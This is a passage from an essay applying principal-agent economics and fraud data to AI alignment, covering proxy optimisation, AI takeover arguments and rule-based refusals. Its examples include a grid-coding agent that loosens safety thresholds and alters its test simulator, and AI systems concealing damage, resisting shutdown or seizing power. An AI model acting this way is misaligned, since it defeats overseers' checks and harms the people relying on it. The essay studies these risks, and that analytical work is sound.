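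The principal's own share has a similar lower bound. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved that when the agent has *n* possible actions, she can secure at least 1/*n* of the greatest possible surplus by paying the agent a fixed fraction of the results. If she also does not know which of *T* types of agent she has hired, the ratio of the greatest surplus to what she earns from such a contract can grow in proportion to *n* log *T*, according to *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020).

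An agent with very many actions can waste most of what a project might have earned, but he cannot leave the principal poorer than she was. Economists' models rule this out by assuming that every outcome is worth zero or more to the principal and that the agent always has some action that takes no effort, so the worst he can do is no work.

### Actions the principal has not thought of

Carlier and Davidson complained that nearly all agency models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. Gabriel Carroll's 2015 model, which Dütting and colleagues summarise, is an exception. It assumes that the principal knows some of the agent's actions and that the agent may have any number of others. The contract with the best worst case for the principal then pays the agent a fixed share of the results.

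Paying the consultant a share of the results protects the owner even if he can take actions she has never heard of. Suppose she knows of one action that would bring in 100 on average and cost him 10, and she offers him half. He can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from that action, so he will prefer another only if his half of its results averages at least 40. Her half would then also average at least 40, whatever the action is.

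Unawareness alone therefore does not remove the bound. But the calculation assumes that the agent cares only about his share and that he loses when the owner does. Suppose the consultant finds a gamble with a one-in-five chance of earning the owner 1,000 and a four-in-five chance of costing her 1,000. He takes half of any gain and pays nothing towards a loss, so he expects to gain 100 and prefers the gamble. She expects to lose 700. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes a similar problem with an AI assistant. The assistant faces no further consequences once a dissatisfied user ends the conversation, but a highly disruptive answer may continue to harm the user long afterwards.

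### An expert with a bias

Some agents will work without a bonus but want a slightly different result. Suppose the owner must decide how deep to dig her foundations. As far as she knows, the right depth is equally likely to be anywhere between one and two metres, depending on the soil. A surveyor can measure it exactly, but he prefers to dig *b* metres deeper than she would, perhaps because surveyors don't get sued over foundations that are too deep. Her loss is the square of the difference between the depth he digs and the right depth, so large errors are disproportionately worse than small ones.

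If she leaves the decision to him, the foundations are always *b* too deep and she loses *b*². If she decides alone, her best choice is 1.5 metres. Writing *θ* for the right depth beyond the first metre, her average loss is then

∫₀¹ (*θ* − ½)² d*θ* = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

She should delegate whenever *b*² is less than 1/12, that is, when *b* is below about 0.29 metres. A surveyor who overdigs by 20 centimetres gives her a loss of 0.04, less than half of what she would lose by guessing.

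She can reduce her average loss further by letting him choose any depth up to a limit. If she sets the limit at 2 − *b* metres, her average loss falls to *b*² − 4*b*³/3. For a 20-centimetre bias, the limit is 1.8 metres and the loss is about 0.029. With the right limit, she benefits from his knowledge as long as his bias is less than half a metre.

Doubling the bias quadruples the loss here, so the loss is not strictly proportional to the misalignment. But Hanson's suspicion that abler agents are better agents is right in this model. If the surveyor's measurements contain random errors with variance *v*, her expected loss from delegating is *b*² + *v*, so she always gains from hiring a more accurate surveyor. This depends on *b* staying fixed as *v* falls. In the model, a more skilled surveyor knows more about the soil but has no new ways to act on that knowledge.

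### The right not to delegate

The owner can refuse the consultant's terms and ignore the surveyor's advice. In both models she compares what she expects with the agent's help to what she expects without it, and chooses the better option. Her agency loss therefore cannot exceed what a perfectly faithful agent would have added, as in the house example.

Economists usually include the principal's right to refuse in their models without comment. They assume that refusing leaves her with what she had, and that she can tell in advance which choice is better for her. A much more capable agent might mislead her about which is better.

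### A bound for small differences in goals

The results so far concern particular jobs, but a more general bound covers any job at all. Suppose that an agent chooses among some set of options to maximise *U* + *εV*. Here *U* is how good an option is for the principal, *V* is how much it gives the agent of something else that he wants, and *ε* is a small weight. Let *P* be the option that the principal would choose and *A* the one that the agent chooses. Since he likes *A* at least as much as *P*,

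*U*(*A*) + *εV*(*A*) ≥ *U*(*P*) + *εV*(*P*),

and rearranging gives

*U*(*P*) − *U*(*A*) ≤ *ε* [*V*(*A*) − *V*(*P*)].

The left side is the agency loss. It is at most *ε* times the extra *V* the agent obtains, and so at most *ε* times the range of *V*. If *U* runs from 0 to 100, *V* has a range of 10, and *ε* is 0.01, the principal loses at most 0.1. If *ε* doubles, the limit doubles to 0.2.

This is probably the best formal argument for proportionate losses. It requires no contract, court or inspector. It also works for an agent of any intelligence, because better reasoning only helps him find his favourite option more reliably. But the bound on losses is proportional to *ε* only while the set of options stays the same.

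Suppose a more capable agent can do things that raise the range of *V* from 10 to 10,000. For example, a contractor who likes money can pad his invoices, but one who can also get into the owner's bank account has far more to gain. If *ε* stays at 0.01, the most the principal can lose rises from 0.1 to 100, which is everything. To bring the limit back down to 0.1, *ε* would have to fall to 0.00001, which means the agent's goals would have to be a thousand times closer to hers.

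The principal may lose nothing even when the guarantee is useless. The agent would now sacrifice up to 100 units of *U* for 10,000 units of *V*, but he may never face that trade. If the option that gives him 10,000 also leaves her with 100, she loses nothing. If it leaves her with 1, and every other option gives him no *V* and her at most 100, he compares 1 + 100 with 100 and takes it for a net gain of 1, while she loses 99. New options are therefore dangerous when gaining *V* means losing *U*. They may also help her, because some may be better for her than anything previously available.

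The possible loss also depends on the shape of *V*. Some desires are easy to satisfy, such as a contractor's desire for long lunches. If *V* is the natural logarithm of an agent's resources, multiplying those resources by a thousand adds only 6.9 to *V*, and at *ε* = 0.01 it adds only 0.07 to the possible loss. If *V* is instead proportional to resources, the possible loss also grows a thousandfold. The mathematics doesn't determine which shape the stray goals of a trained AI system would have.

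### Tasks that nobody rewards

The bound also assumes that the agent gives the principal's goals their full weight. The contractor who cares about everything except drainage violates this assumption, because his goal is *U* minus the value of the drainage. In the formula, *ε* is then 1 and *V* is highest when the drainage is worst, so the loss can be as large as the difference in value between perfect drainage and a collapsed hillside.

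Ordinary incentives can produce neglect of this kind. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond strongly to incentive pay. When a job has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well, a bonus for those tasks draws effort away from the others.

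As an illustration, suppose a teacher on a flat salary will work 40 hours a week and does not mind how she divides them. Her pupils need both exam practice and a real understanding of the subject, and they gain 2√(*xy*) from *x* hours of one and *y* hours of the other. If she splits her time evenly, they gain 40. The school then offers a bonus for exam results, and she works 50 hours, all on exam practice. Her measured results improve, but by this formula her pupils gain nothing.

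The school can fix this by dropping the bonus or by giving the two tasks to different teachers. A flat salary works because people do tasks that earn them nothing extra out of habit and professional pride. But an agent that maximises only its stated objective gives no weight to anything the objective leaves out.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that designers should expect such gaps. Designers can't routinely write a perfect reward function, the formula that scores what an AI system achieves, for reasons similar to why nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency. People who sign incomplete contracts often plan to renegotiate them later, or expect a court to fill the gaps.

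### What happens to an omitted attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when nobody fills the gaps in an AI agent's objective. In the model, the principal values *L* attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The principal gives the agent an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the agent pursues it as far as it can.

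If the agent's work settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. Otherwise, the agent could still improve its score by lowering an unmentioned attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one that counts, so the state would not be final.

How much this hurts the principal depends on the floor. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The value of the world is *x* + *y*, and resources limit it to states in which 2*ˣ* + 2*ʸ* is at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone, with both floors at zero, ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a slight gain if the world started with 2 of each, for a total of 4, but a loss if it started with 3 of each, for a total of 6.

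If the floor for beauty is lowered to −100 and nothing else changes, the agent gives up another 100 units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness, because its objective gives no weight to beauty. The value of the world falls to about −96.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this last step. For any level of value, however low, the agent will eventually push the principal down to that level or below if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of the kind they consider if and only if the problem satisfies a condition called compactness. Roughly, compactness means that a big enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce it, since each further gain in one attribute then requires giving up more of the others. The theorem also assumes that the objective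 never changes and that the agent pursues it without limit.

In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but score the system only on revenue and engagement. The total value rises at first and then falls, and the same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose. Under the example's resource constraint, the ideal mix gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Fully optimising two attributes raises each to about 7.1 and leaves the others at zero, for a total of about 14. The loss is limited to about 30 per cent of the ideal because the ignored attributes do not fall below zero.

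Neth objects that the theorem proves harm only if floors are low, and they may not be. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) made a similar point, summarising the theorem as roughly that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. Neth also objects to compactness because it rules out any measure of value that has a worst possible level. People can surely suffer from a bad proxy even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

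He proposes a different condition under which an agent that fully optimises the proxy must leave people worse off than they are now. The condition is that some attribute the proxy omits is above its floor today, and any possible world in which it fell to its floor would be worse than today's. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications will eventually produce papers of no significance, and no number of those would make up for the research it used to do.

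Neth's condition does not lead to unlimited losses, but the losses do exceed the ceiling, since the principal would have done better without the agent. Neth distinguishes losses against the ideal from losses against the status quo. A principal can fall well short of the ideal and still be better off for having delegated. Neither kind of result shows how long the decline takes. An agent that works slowly, or for a short time, may only benefit the principal.

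Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined how the principal can respond. If she must prepare for the worst possible agent, she should switch it off immediately, because even a brief run might destroy a great deal of something she didn't mention in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere. She then gains and loses nothing, as if she had exercised her right not to delegate.

The principal does better if the agent wastes nothing, lowering an attribute left out of its objective only to raise one that is included. She can then give it an objective that covers whatever matters most at the moment and revise the objective as conditions change. If the agent also leaves the omitted attributes alone while it works, a series of such revisions leads to the best possible state. But the agent must change the world slowly enough for her to react, and must not stop her from revising its objective. Neth adds that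 the principal would sometimes have to measure the attributes she left out, even though attributes are usually left out because they are hard to measure.

### Capable agents with a fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about her preferences to be safe. It considers objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. These are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it.

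Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any outcome below a safety threshold, which they set between the results of two robots. The first has an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and maximises a randomly generated objective, so it rearranges the world into something that people would almost certainly hate. In their account, the danger comes from competence, since an agent that acts at random is safe.

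One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. The company scores it on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The company could correct either trick after noticing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

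Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the information, in bits, that the objective must carry about what the designer really wants. The limit is

*D* / *p*.

The number *p* is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might meet. *D* measures how far the safety threshold lies above the results of pursuing an arbitrary objective. Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The limit grows as *p* shrinks because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. If her favourite is impossible, the agent needs to know her next choice, and the one after that.

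The amount of information required depends heavily on the inputs. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and pursuing an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the objective must then carry at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which a designer could plausibly supply. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure because they suggest that a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. They proved the formula, but their conclusion that no designer could provide enough information rests on these rough estimates.

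The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. In a second version, the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, since the outcomes in a group are likely to be possible or impossible together. It would help a great deal if whether each outcome was possible were independent of the others. For example, if each had a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, a group of ten million would almost certainly include a possible one, and the designer would need very few alternatives.

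The theorem also doesn't directly describe current practice. Companies often train a system for a limited time and then release it with its parameters fixed, and the released system may not be maximising its training objective. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe.

Even so, they show precisely why a more capable agent could be worse. Under their conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed and imperfect objective causes a catastrophe. They also prove that if the designer suitably restrains the agent's capabilities, even a little information about her preferences can be enough to make it better than no agent, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". In the surveyor's case, by contrast, more skill always helped, because his bias could never exceed *b*.

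### Delegating some decisions and not others

A principal need not delegate every decision. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) distinguish how accurate an agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to the principal's, and which options are available to it (its reach). They first ask when a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision.

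They find that this requires nearly perfect alignment. If she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, she would have to find that it shares all her preferences between options. Intuitively, any two options on which she and the agent disagree could be the decision she hands over, and she would then regret handing it over. The general bound likewise guarantees nothing when the range of *V* is unlimited, unless *ε* is zero.

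The test is so strict that failing it is not very alarming. An agent fails if it would paint one door the wrong colour, even if it would never do anything worse.

Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut. If she always opens it, she gains 2 on average. Bob knows one value that is not in the box. If he shared Alice's values, his decisions would earn her 2.33 on average. But he values the contents at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens a bad box or leaves a good one shut. If he decides, she gets 1.92 on average. His knowledge adds 0.33 and his bias takes away 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

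An agent's access to better options can make delegation worthwhile. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, while Bob has access to the same three and two better ones. They hold the same beliefs, want the same things and open a box only if its average value is not negative. If each of them gets one of their available boxes at random, Alice gains 0.67 on average and Bob 1.9. She would profit from delegating to him even if he kept up to 1.23 for himself each time. Herrmann and colleagues add that it can make sense for her to delegate even to an agent that tries to minimise her payoff, if its worst option is better than her best.

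Greater reach can also make things much worse. Suppose Bob gains access to a sixth box, which costs Alice 20 and pays him privately, and he opens it whenever he gets it. Her average result falls from a gain of 1.9 to a loss of 1.75, although he treats the other five boxes exactly as before.

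## What human agents take and what holds them back

We need records of real conduct to know how much human agents take, because a model can only show how much they might take. Economists and fraud examiners have measured idle time, theft and false accounting among people who work for others. Most of the losses they found are modest and a few are enormous, but some losses are never discovered.

### Idle time

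Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh, in *Unemployment and Effort at Work*, measured the mildest form of shirking. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which people list what they did the previous day and where. Their main sample is 35,548 diaries from 2003 to 2012, each covering a day when an employee went to work.

The average employee spent about 8 hours and 20 minutes at the workplace and did no work for 34 minutes of it, or 6.9 per cent. Employees spent a little over half of this idle time eating and most of the rest on leisure. A third of employees reported no idle time. The others averaged just over 50 minutes, and about 1 per cent of the sample did no work all day.

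Not all of the 34 minutes is agency loss. Self-employed people have no boss to cheat, yet 41 per cent of them reported some idle time, compared with 66 per cent of employees. Employers may also tolerate idleness when they have few orders. Where unemployment was higher, a smaller share of employees reported any idle time, perhaps because they feared for their jobs, but the employees who reported some idle time reported more of it.

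The diaries also miss much shirking, because they depend on people's own accounts, and someone who works slowly or badly all day reports no idle time. Managers reported less idleness than almost any other group, even after Burda and colleagues controlled for education, hours and industry. But a manager can also shirk by choosing projects that suit him, and he would record that time as work.

Hanson's picture fits idle time better than any other form of shirking. An employee can waste at most the whole day, so his employer loses at most that day's wages and whatever the employee would have produced.

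### Fraud by rank

Employees who steal can take much more than their wages. For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked its examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 of someone defrauding their own employer. It received 2,402 usable answers from 143 countries and territories.

| Offender | Share of cases | Median loss | Mean loss | Median duration |
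|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | $890,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | $1,183,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | $4,198,000 | 23 months |

Losses from fraud rise with the perpetrator's authority. Executives' frauds last almost three times as long as employees' and cost roughly three times as much per month. Losses are also larger when people collude. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more worked together, probably in part because a group can get round controls that would stop an individual.

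The ninefold difference in losses between executives and employees may not be disproportionate, since an executive may control hundreds of times as much money as a clerk. ACFE did not report how much each offender could have taken, so we can't tell from its figures whether losses rise faster or more slowly than authority.

The typical loss per fraud hardly depends on the size of the victim. The median loss was $126,000 in organisations with fewer than 100 employees and $123,000 in those with 10,000 or more. Hanson expects losses to double when the value of the work doubles, but that does not hold for individual frauds, because a thief takes what his own job gives him access to. Total losses might still grow in proportion if larger organisations suffer more frauds.

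The mean loss across all cases was $1,457,000, about 14 times the median of $104,000. A rough calculation shows how concentrated the damage is. A quarter of the cases cost at most $22,000, half cost at most $104,000 and three-quarters cost at most $600,000. The cheapest three-quarters therefore contribute at most

(22,000 + 104,000 + 600,000) / 4 = $181,500

to the mean, so the most expensive quarter caused at least 87 per cent of the losses. The true share is probably higher, because ACFE capped the largest losses before averaging them. On the other hand, some of the largest figures come from false financial statements, for which ACFE counted the whole misstated amount as the loss.

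Each examiner described their largest case, so these cases are not a random sample and the typical fraud is probably smaller. ACFE also reports that organisations lose 5 per cent of revenue to fraud each year, but this figure is the examiners' opinion and was not calculated from the cases.

### One trader at Barings

Average losses from misbehaving agents can hide a few very large ones, such as the loss that destroyed Barings, a London merchant bank dating from 1762. Nick Leeson ran the bank's futures trading in Singapore and also supervised the staff who recorded and settled his trades, so nobody independent checked them. From 1992 he hid his losses in an account meant for errors and made ever larger bets to win the money back. Barings failed in February 1995, after he had lost about £830 million, more than the bank's capital, and the Dutch group ING bought it for £1.

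If one of 10,000 traders at many different banks did what Leeson did and the rest were perfectly honest, the average loss would be £83,000 per trader. That looks like ordinary padding, and a bank that knew only the average might treat it as a normal cost of business, even though the loss would have destroyed the bank that employed the one bad trader.

Leeson apparently did not set out to ruin his employer, Barings. Like the consultant, he had a one-sided gamble, since the bank bore nearly all of any loss. He kept coming to work for more than two years while he gambled. Barings would have been far better off if it had never sent him to Singapore.

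The ceiling on agency loss failed here for the two reasons the house example suggested. Barings could not see that delegating had left it worse off, because Leeson controlled the records. His trades also risked everything the bank owned, not just the money it had meant to stake in Singapore. He could do this without superhuman abilities because Barings had given him two jobs that a careful bank would have given to different people.

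### Fraud that nobody notices

Every case that ACFE counted is one that somebody caught, and 43 per cent came to light through a tip. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how much fraud stays hidden in large American companies. They started from an identity:

share of firms committing fraud = share committing fraud and caught / chance that a fraud is caught.

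The share of firms caught committing fraud is public, but the chance that a fraudulent firm gets caught has to be estimated. Dyck and colleagues estimated it using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched their accounts for the next scandal. The study looked only at frauds that had begun before then, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

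For example, suppose investigators expose old frauds at 3 per cent of Andersen's former clients, which received extra scrutiny, and at 1 per cent of other firms. If both groups had cheated equally often, ordinary scrutiny catches at most one fraud in three. It may catch fewer, because the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds too.

Their best estimate was about a third, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. This implies that 10 per cent of large listed firms commit securities fraud in an average year (interval 7 to 14 per cent). Misreporting is much more common, with 41 per cent of firms misstating their accounts in an average year, not counting clerical errors.

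Dyck and colleagues estimated the cost of securities fraud using earlier research, which suggested that a firm loses about 25 per cent of its equity value if the fraud comes out and 11 per cent if it does not. With a third of frauds detected, the average loss is about 16 per cent. Since one firm in ten is committing fraud, shareholders as a whole lose about 1.6 per cent of their equity each year, or $830 billion in 2021.

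The estimate has several weak points. Companies settled these cases out of court, so the frauds are alleged and nobody proved intent. The method also assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other firms, which earlier studies support. The 2021 figure applies a rate from around the turn of the century to a much larger stock market. Finally, the fall in a company's value doesn't measure what its managers gained. A manager who inflates profits to earn a bonus may cost shareholders many times what he receives, so an agent's rent can be a poor guide to the principal's loss.

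Someone who owns shares in every company can tolerate losing 1.6 per cent a year, but someone whose savings are all in one fraudulent company may lose a quarter of them. People can spread their money among many managers, but humanity could not spread its risks like this if most AI agents came from a few developers and shared the same faults.

### What a chief executive could cost

A chief executive can do great damage without breaking any law, by neglecting the business or running it for his own benefit. Gayle and Miller (2009), in *Has Moral Hazard Become a More Important Factor in Managerial Compensation?*, studied this indirectly by fitting a principal-agent model to data on executives' pay and company returns from two periods spanning 60 years.

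In such a model, pay has to give executives a reason to work honestly, so how steeply it rises with returns can help researchers estimate what an executive would gain by serving himself and what shareholders would lose if he did. Gayle and Miller found that conflicts of interest are greater in large firms, where the best contract ties an executive's wealth more closely to the firm's results. Growth in the size of firms largely explains why executive pay rose and became more variable.

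Suppose a self-serving chief executive lowers a company's value by 2 per cent. This costs shareholders $2 million if the company is worth $100 million, and $1 billion if it is worth $50 billion. The larger company's owners can afford to pay him a great deal to prevent that loss.

In this model, the pay contract prevents most of the loss that a shirking executive would otherwise cause. The losses observed among senior managers may therefore be modest because firms take expensive precautions, rather than because shirking would do little harm. The estimate assumes that boards set pay in shareholders' interests, which a board full of the chief executive's friends may not do.

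### Honesty when nobody can check

Pay, supervision and fear of punishment could in principle explain all the restraint described so far. Field experiments that vary supervision test part of this explanation. Psychologists and economists have also isolated people's internal restraint by letting them lie with no risk of exposure.

In the most common design, a volunteer rolls a die or flips a coin in private, reports the result and receives more money for some results than for others. The experimenter cannot tell whether any one person lied, but knows what the average would be if everyone told the truth. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

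If reporting heads on a coin flip pays $10 and reporting tails pays nothing, honest people average $5 and people who always claim heads get $10. If people give up three-quarters of the possible gain from lying, they average $6.25, which is the result when one in four of those who flip tails reports heads.

In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler and colleagues then tested rival explanations with new experiments and concluded that people mainly want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. An agent who only wants to be seen as honest has no reason to hold back from betrayal when he is sure that nobody will ever suspect him.

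Lying about a die roll is very different from embezzlement. Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which behaviour in the task correlates with cheating outside the laboratory, but the sums at stake are small. *The truth about lies* (2019), which pooled 565 experiments of four kinds, found that dishonesty depends partly on the size of the reward.

Cohn and colleagues (2019) tested honesty with larger sums in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*. Their assistants handed more than 17,000 wallets to staff at banks, hotels, post offices and other public places in 355 cities in 40 countries, saying they had found each one in the street. Each wallet had the supposed owner's email address visible inside. Staff contacted the owner of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with about $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where some wallets held about $94, the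 rates were 46 per cent with no money, 61 per cent with $13 and 72 per cent with $94.

People were more likely to contact a wallet's owner when it held more money, which surprised the economists asked to predict the results. Cohn and colleagues' explanation is that keeping a fuller wallet feels more like stealing. In terms of the betrayal condition, *I*, the aversion to the act, rose along with *G*, the pay-out. If *I* always kept pace, a larger prize would never make betrayal more tempting. But nobody has tested this with $10 million, and more than a quarter of the people given a wallet with $94 did not contact the owner.

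Employers cannot easily tell in advance which employees will commit fraud. Among the offenders in ACFE's data, 88 per cent had never been charged with fraud, and 85 per cent were not known to have been punished or dismissed for fraud at work.

An AI system could, in principle, be more honest than any of these people, because developers can directly train it not to lie. They can also test it in thousands of situations, which no employer can do with a job applicant. Developers can easily test how a system behaves when the stakes are small, but a test of what it would do with a real chance to seize something enormous is either dangerous or unrealistic.

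### Appetite, fear and time

Most people, honest or not, want only so much money, and they fear prison more than they want luxuries. Both facts strongly affect when an agent gains by betraying the principal.

Suppose the employee who could hack her company's payment system has no scruples. Her savings and future earnings are worth $1 million, which she keeps if she does nothing. If she tries and fails, she is left with $100,000. The table shows how likely success must be for the theft to be worth attempting, for two payouts and two ways of valuing money.

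| How she values money | Success leaves her with $10 million | Success leaves her with $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is worth the same (logarithm) | 50% | 33% |
| Each dollar is worth the same (straight line) | 9% | 0.9% |

Economists often assume that the value people get from money grows roughly with its logarithm. Under that assumption, a prize ten times as large makes an agent only somewhat more willing to take risks. If every dollar were worth the same to her, she would risk her whole career for a less than one in a hundred chance of winning the prize.

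An AI system's wants might not level off. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that training will give AI systems a large and complicated mixture of preferences. They think at least one of these is likely to be open-ended, and that one open-ended preference is enough to make the system always want a little more matter and energy.

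The mathematics supports part of this, since a desire for resources that is too weak to notice in ordinary dealings can dominate when the possible gain is large enough. An agent might value resources by their natural logarithm but also attach a tiny constant value, one hundred-millionth of a unit, to every dollar. If its wealth rises from $1 million to $10 million, the logarithm adds 2.3 units and the constant part only 0.09. If its wealth rises to $100 billion instead, the logarithm adds 11.5 units and the constant part about 1,000.

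In his November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith gives two answers. AI systems may not have such a wide variety of wants. And an open-ended want makes taking over attractive in only one respect, so an aversion to the act or to failing could still outweigh that attraction. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume a system so dominant that taking over has almost no downside for it.

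Fear of failure restrains people because each has one career and one life to lose, but it restrains the powerful less. In ACFE's survey, organisations dismissed 75 per cent of the employees who committed fraud but only 52 per cent of the owners and executives who did, and 12 per cent of those owners and executives received no internal punishment. An AI system that runs as many copies may lose little when an operator stops one. A developer could train a system to fear being switched off, but that would give it a reason to resist shutdown.

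Human agents also have limited time. In the earlier example, agents who skimmed 1 per cent a year and reinvested it needed 42 years to match their principals' wealth, which is about the length of a human career. But older offenders in ACFE's cases caused larger losses, with the median rising from $18,000 for those under 26 to $850,000 for those over 60. The oldest group contains only 53 cases, and older people tend to hold more senior posts, but someone close to retirement also has less future income to lose if caught.

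Companies often replace AI models after a year or two, so a single model has much less time to act than a person does. This protects the principal only if the model does not care what happens after it is replaced. Carlsmith points out that businesses will want AI systems that pursue results over several years, but they have no clear commercial reason to want systems that care about the indefinite future. He adds that systems with short time horizons could still do a lot of useful work, such as watching other systems for suspicious behaviour.

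### Unwritten terms

Contracts leave out much of what people refrain from doing. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* illustrates this with a robot that learned in an empty room to carry boxes from one side to the other, earning a reward for each box. When somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because doing so does not reduce its reward.

A human worker with the same contract walks around the vase. She knows that if she broke it, her employer might charge her for it, dismiss her or tell others she is careless, and that she would feel guilty or incompetent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat these consequences as implied terms, which courts and customs supply when the written agreement doesn't mention them.

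Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can predict what the people around them would condemn, as a human worker does, and count that condemnation against an action. They do not recommend giving a robot a fixed list of norms, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, nobody minds a broken vase, but if the patients hold the vase sacred, they may mind very much.

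Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and a good one can now predict that people would object to the broken vase and explain why. Getting a system to act on that prediction is harder. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that external penalties, such as a fine or a lost reputation, would be difficult to carry over to AI, and they see more promise in an artificial counterpart to guilt.

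A developer could build this counterpart so that the system expects a penalty only when people actually condemn it. The system could then avoid the penalty by hiding the broken pieces. Hiding them would not help if the penalty depended on what people would think if they knew everything. Human guilt works at least partly in this second way, as the people who told the truth about their coin flips showed.

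### Refusing instead of sharing values

If human agents are tolerable partly because of human feelings, an AI system without those feelings might be intolerable. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a strong version of this view. Carlsmith reconstructs their argument in steps:

1. Current methods produce AI systems driven by a tangle of strange motives that happened to earn high scores in training.
2. The world that such a system would like best is worthless by human standards.
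3. A superintelligent system could take over and create the world it likes best.
4. If people build superintelligence with current methods, it will therefore take over and leave a world of almost no value to them.

Carlsmith is not sure about the opening premise, because AI systems learn human concepts such as honesty from the text they train on, before developers start to shape their conduct. By contrast, evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares often use as a comparison, could not make early humans care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. Carlsmith still considers it plausible that AI motives will be strange, and he accepts for the sake of argument that a slightly wrong long-term goal would have terrible results if a system pursued it hard enough.

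He thinks an AI system can be safe without the right long-term goal, and that it matters more that the system firmly refuses to deceive its operators, resist shutdown, take control or go rogue in other ways. Even a system with perfect values might seize power, since it could expect to run the world better than people do.

Such a refusal applies to the act rather than its consequences. A person with a strict rule against lying will not lie today, even if telling the truth will lead her to tell five lies later, whereas someone who wanted to minimise the number of lies would lie now. Carlsmith would like AI systems to treat instructions in the same way, judging each action by whether it follows them. Such a system would obey an order to shut down, even though it could not follow any instructions afterwards. In the betrayal condition, this means relying on a large *I* rather than a favourable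 *G*.

Carlsmith believes that a refusal can be slightly wrong without being disastrous. He compares rejecting bad options to sorting photographs with a program. The program's criteria for a cat may differ from ours and still identify almost every real cat. If it searched instead for the most catlike image possible, it would be more likely to find one that met its criteria but not ours. Reshaping the world to fit a goal is more like that search.

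He also imagines an AI system that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout the system's training but differs from it in some other cases. The system is dangerous only if one of those cases gives it a real opportunity to take power and schmonesty permits it to do so. Two honest people can likewise disagree about whether an unusual remark is a lie without either of them being treacherous.

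Yudkowsky has argued that very capable agents will tend to pursue a single consistent goal, because others could lead an inconsistent agent through a series of trades that leaves it where it began, but with less money. This would push capable agents to abandon rules that ignore consequences. Carlsmith replies that it matters how much an agent would lose by being inconsistent. People get further in life through charm and energy than by making themselves immune to such trades, and an agent with rules may lose very little by keeping them.

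His own doubts are more practical. A system with many routes to power can pick one that its scruples permit, such as a plan that technically deceives nobody but is just as harmful as a lie. The rule's weight is also hard to set. If it is too low, a big enough prize will override the rule, but if it is absolute, the system may become so obsessed with any small chance of breaking the rule that it is useless. He favours a heavy but finite weight, which a big enough prize could still outweigh. The system must also refuse to build other AI systems that lack its scruples.

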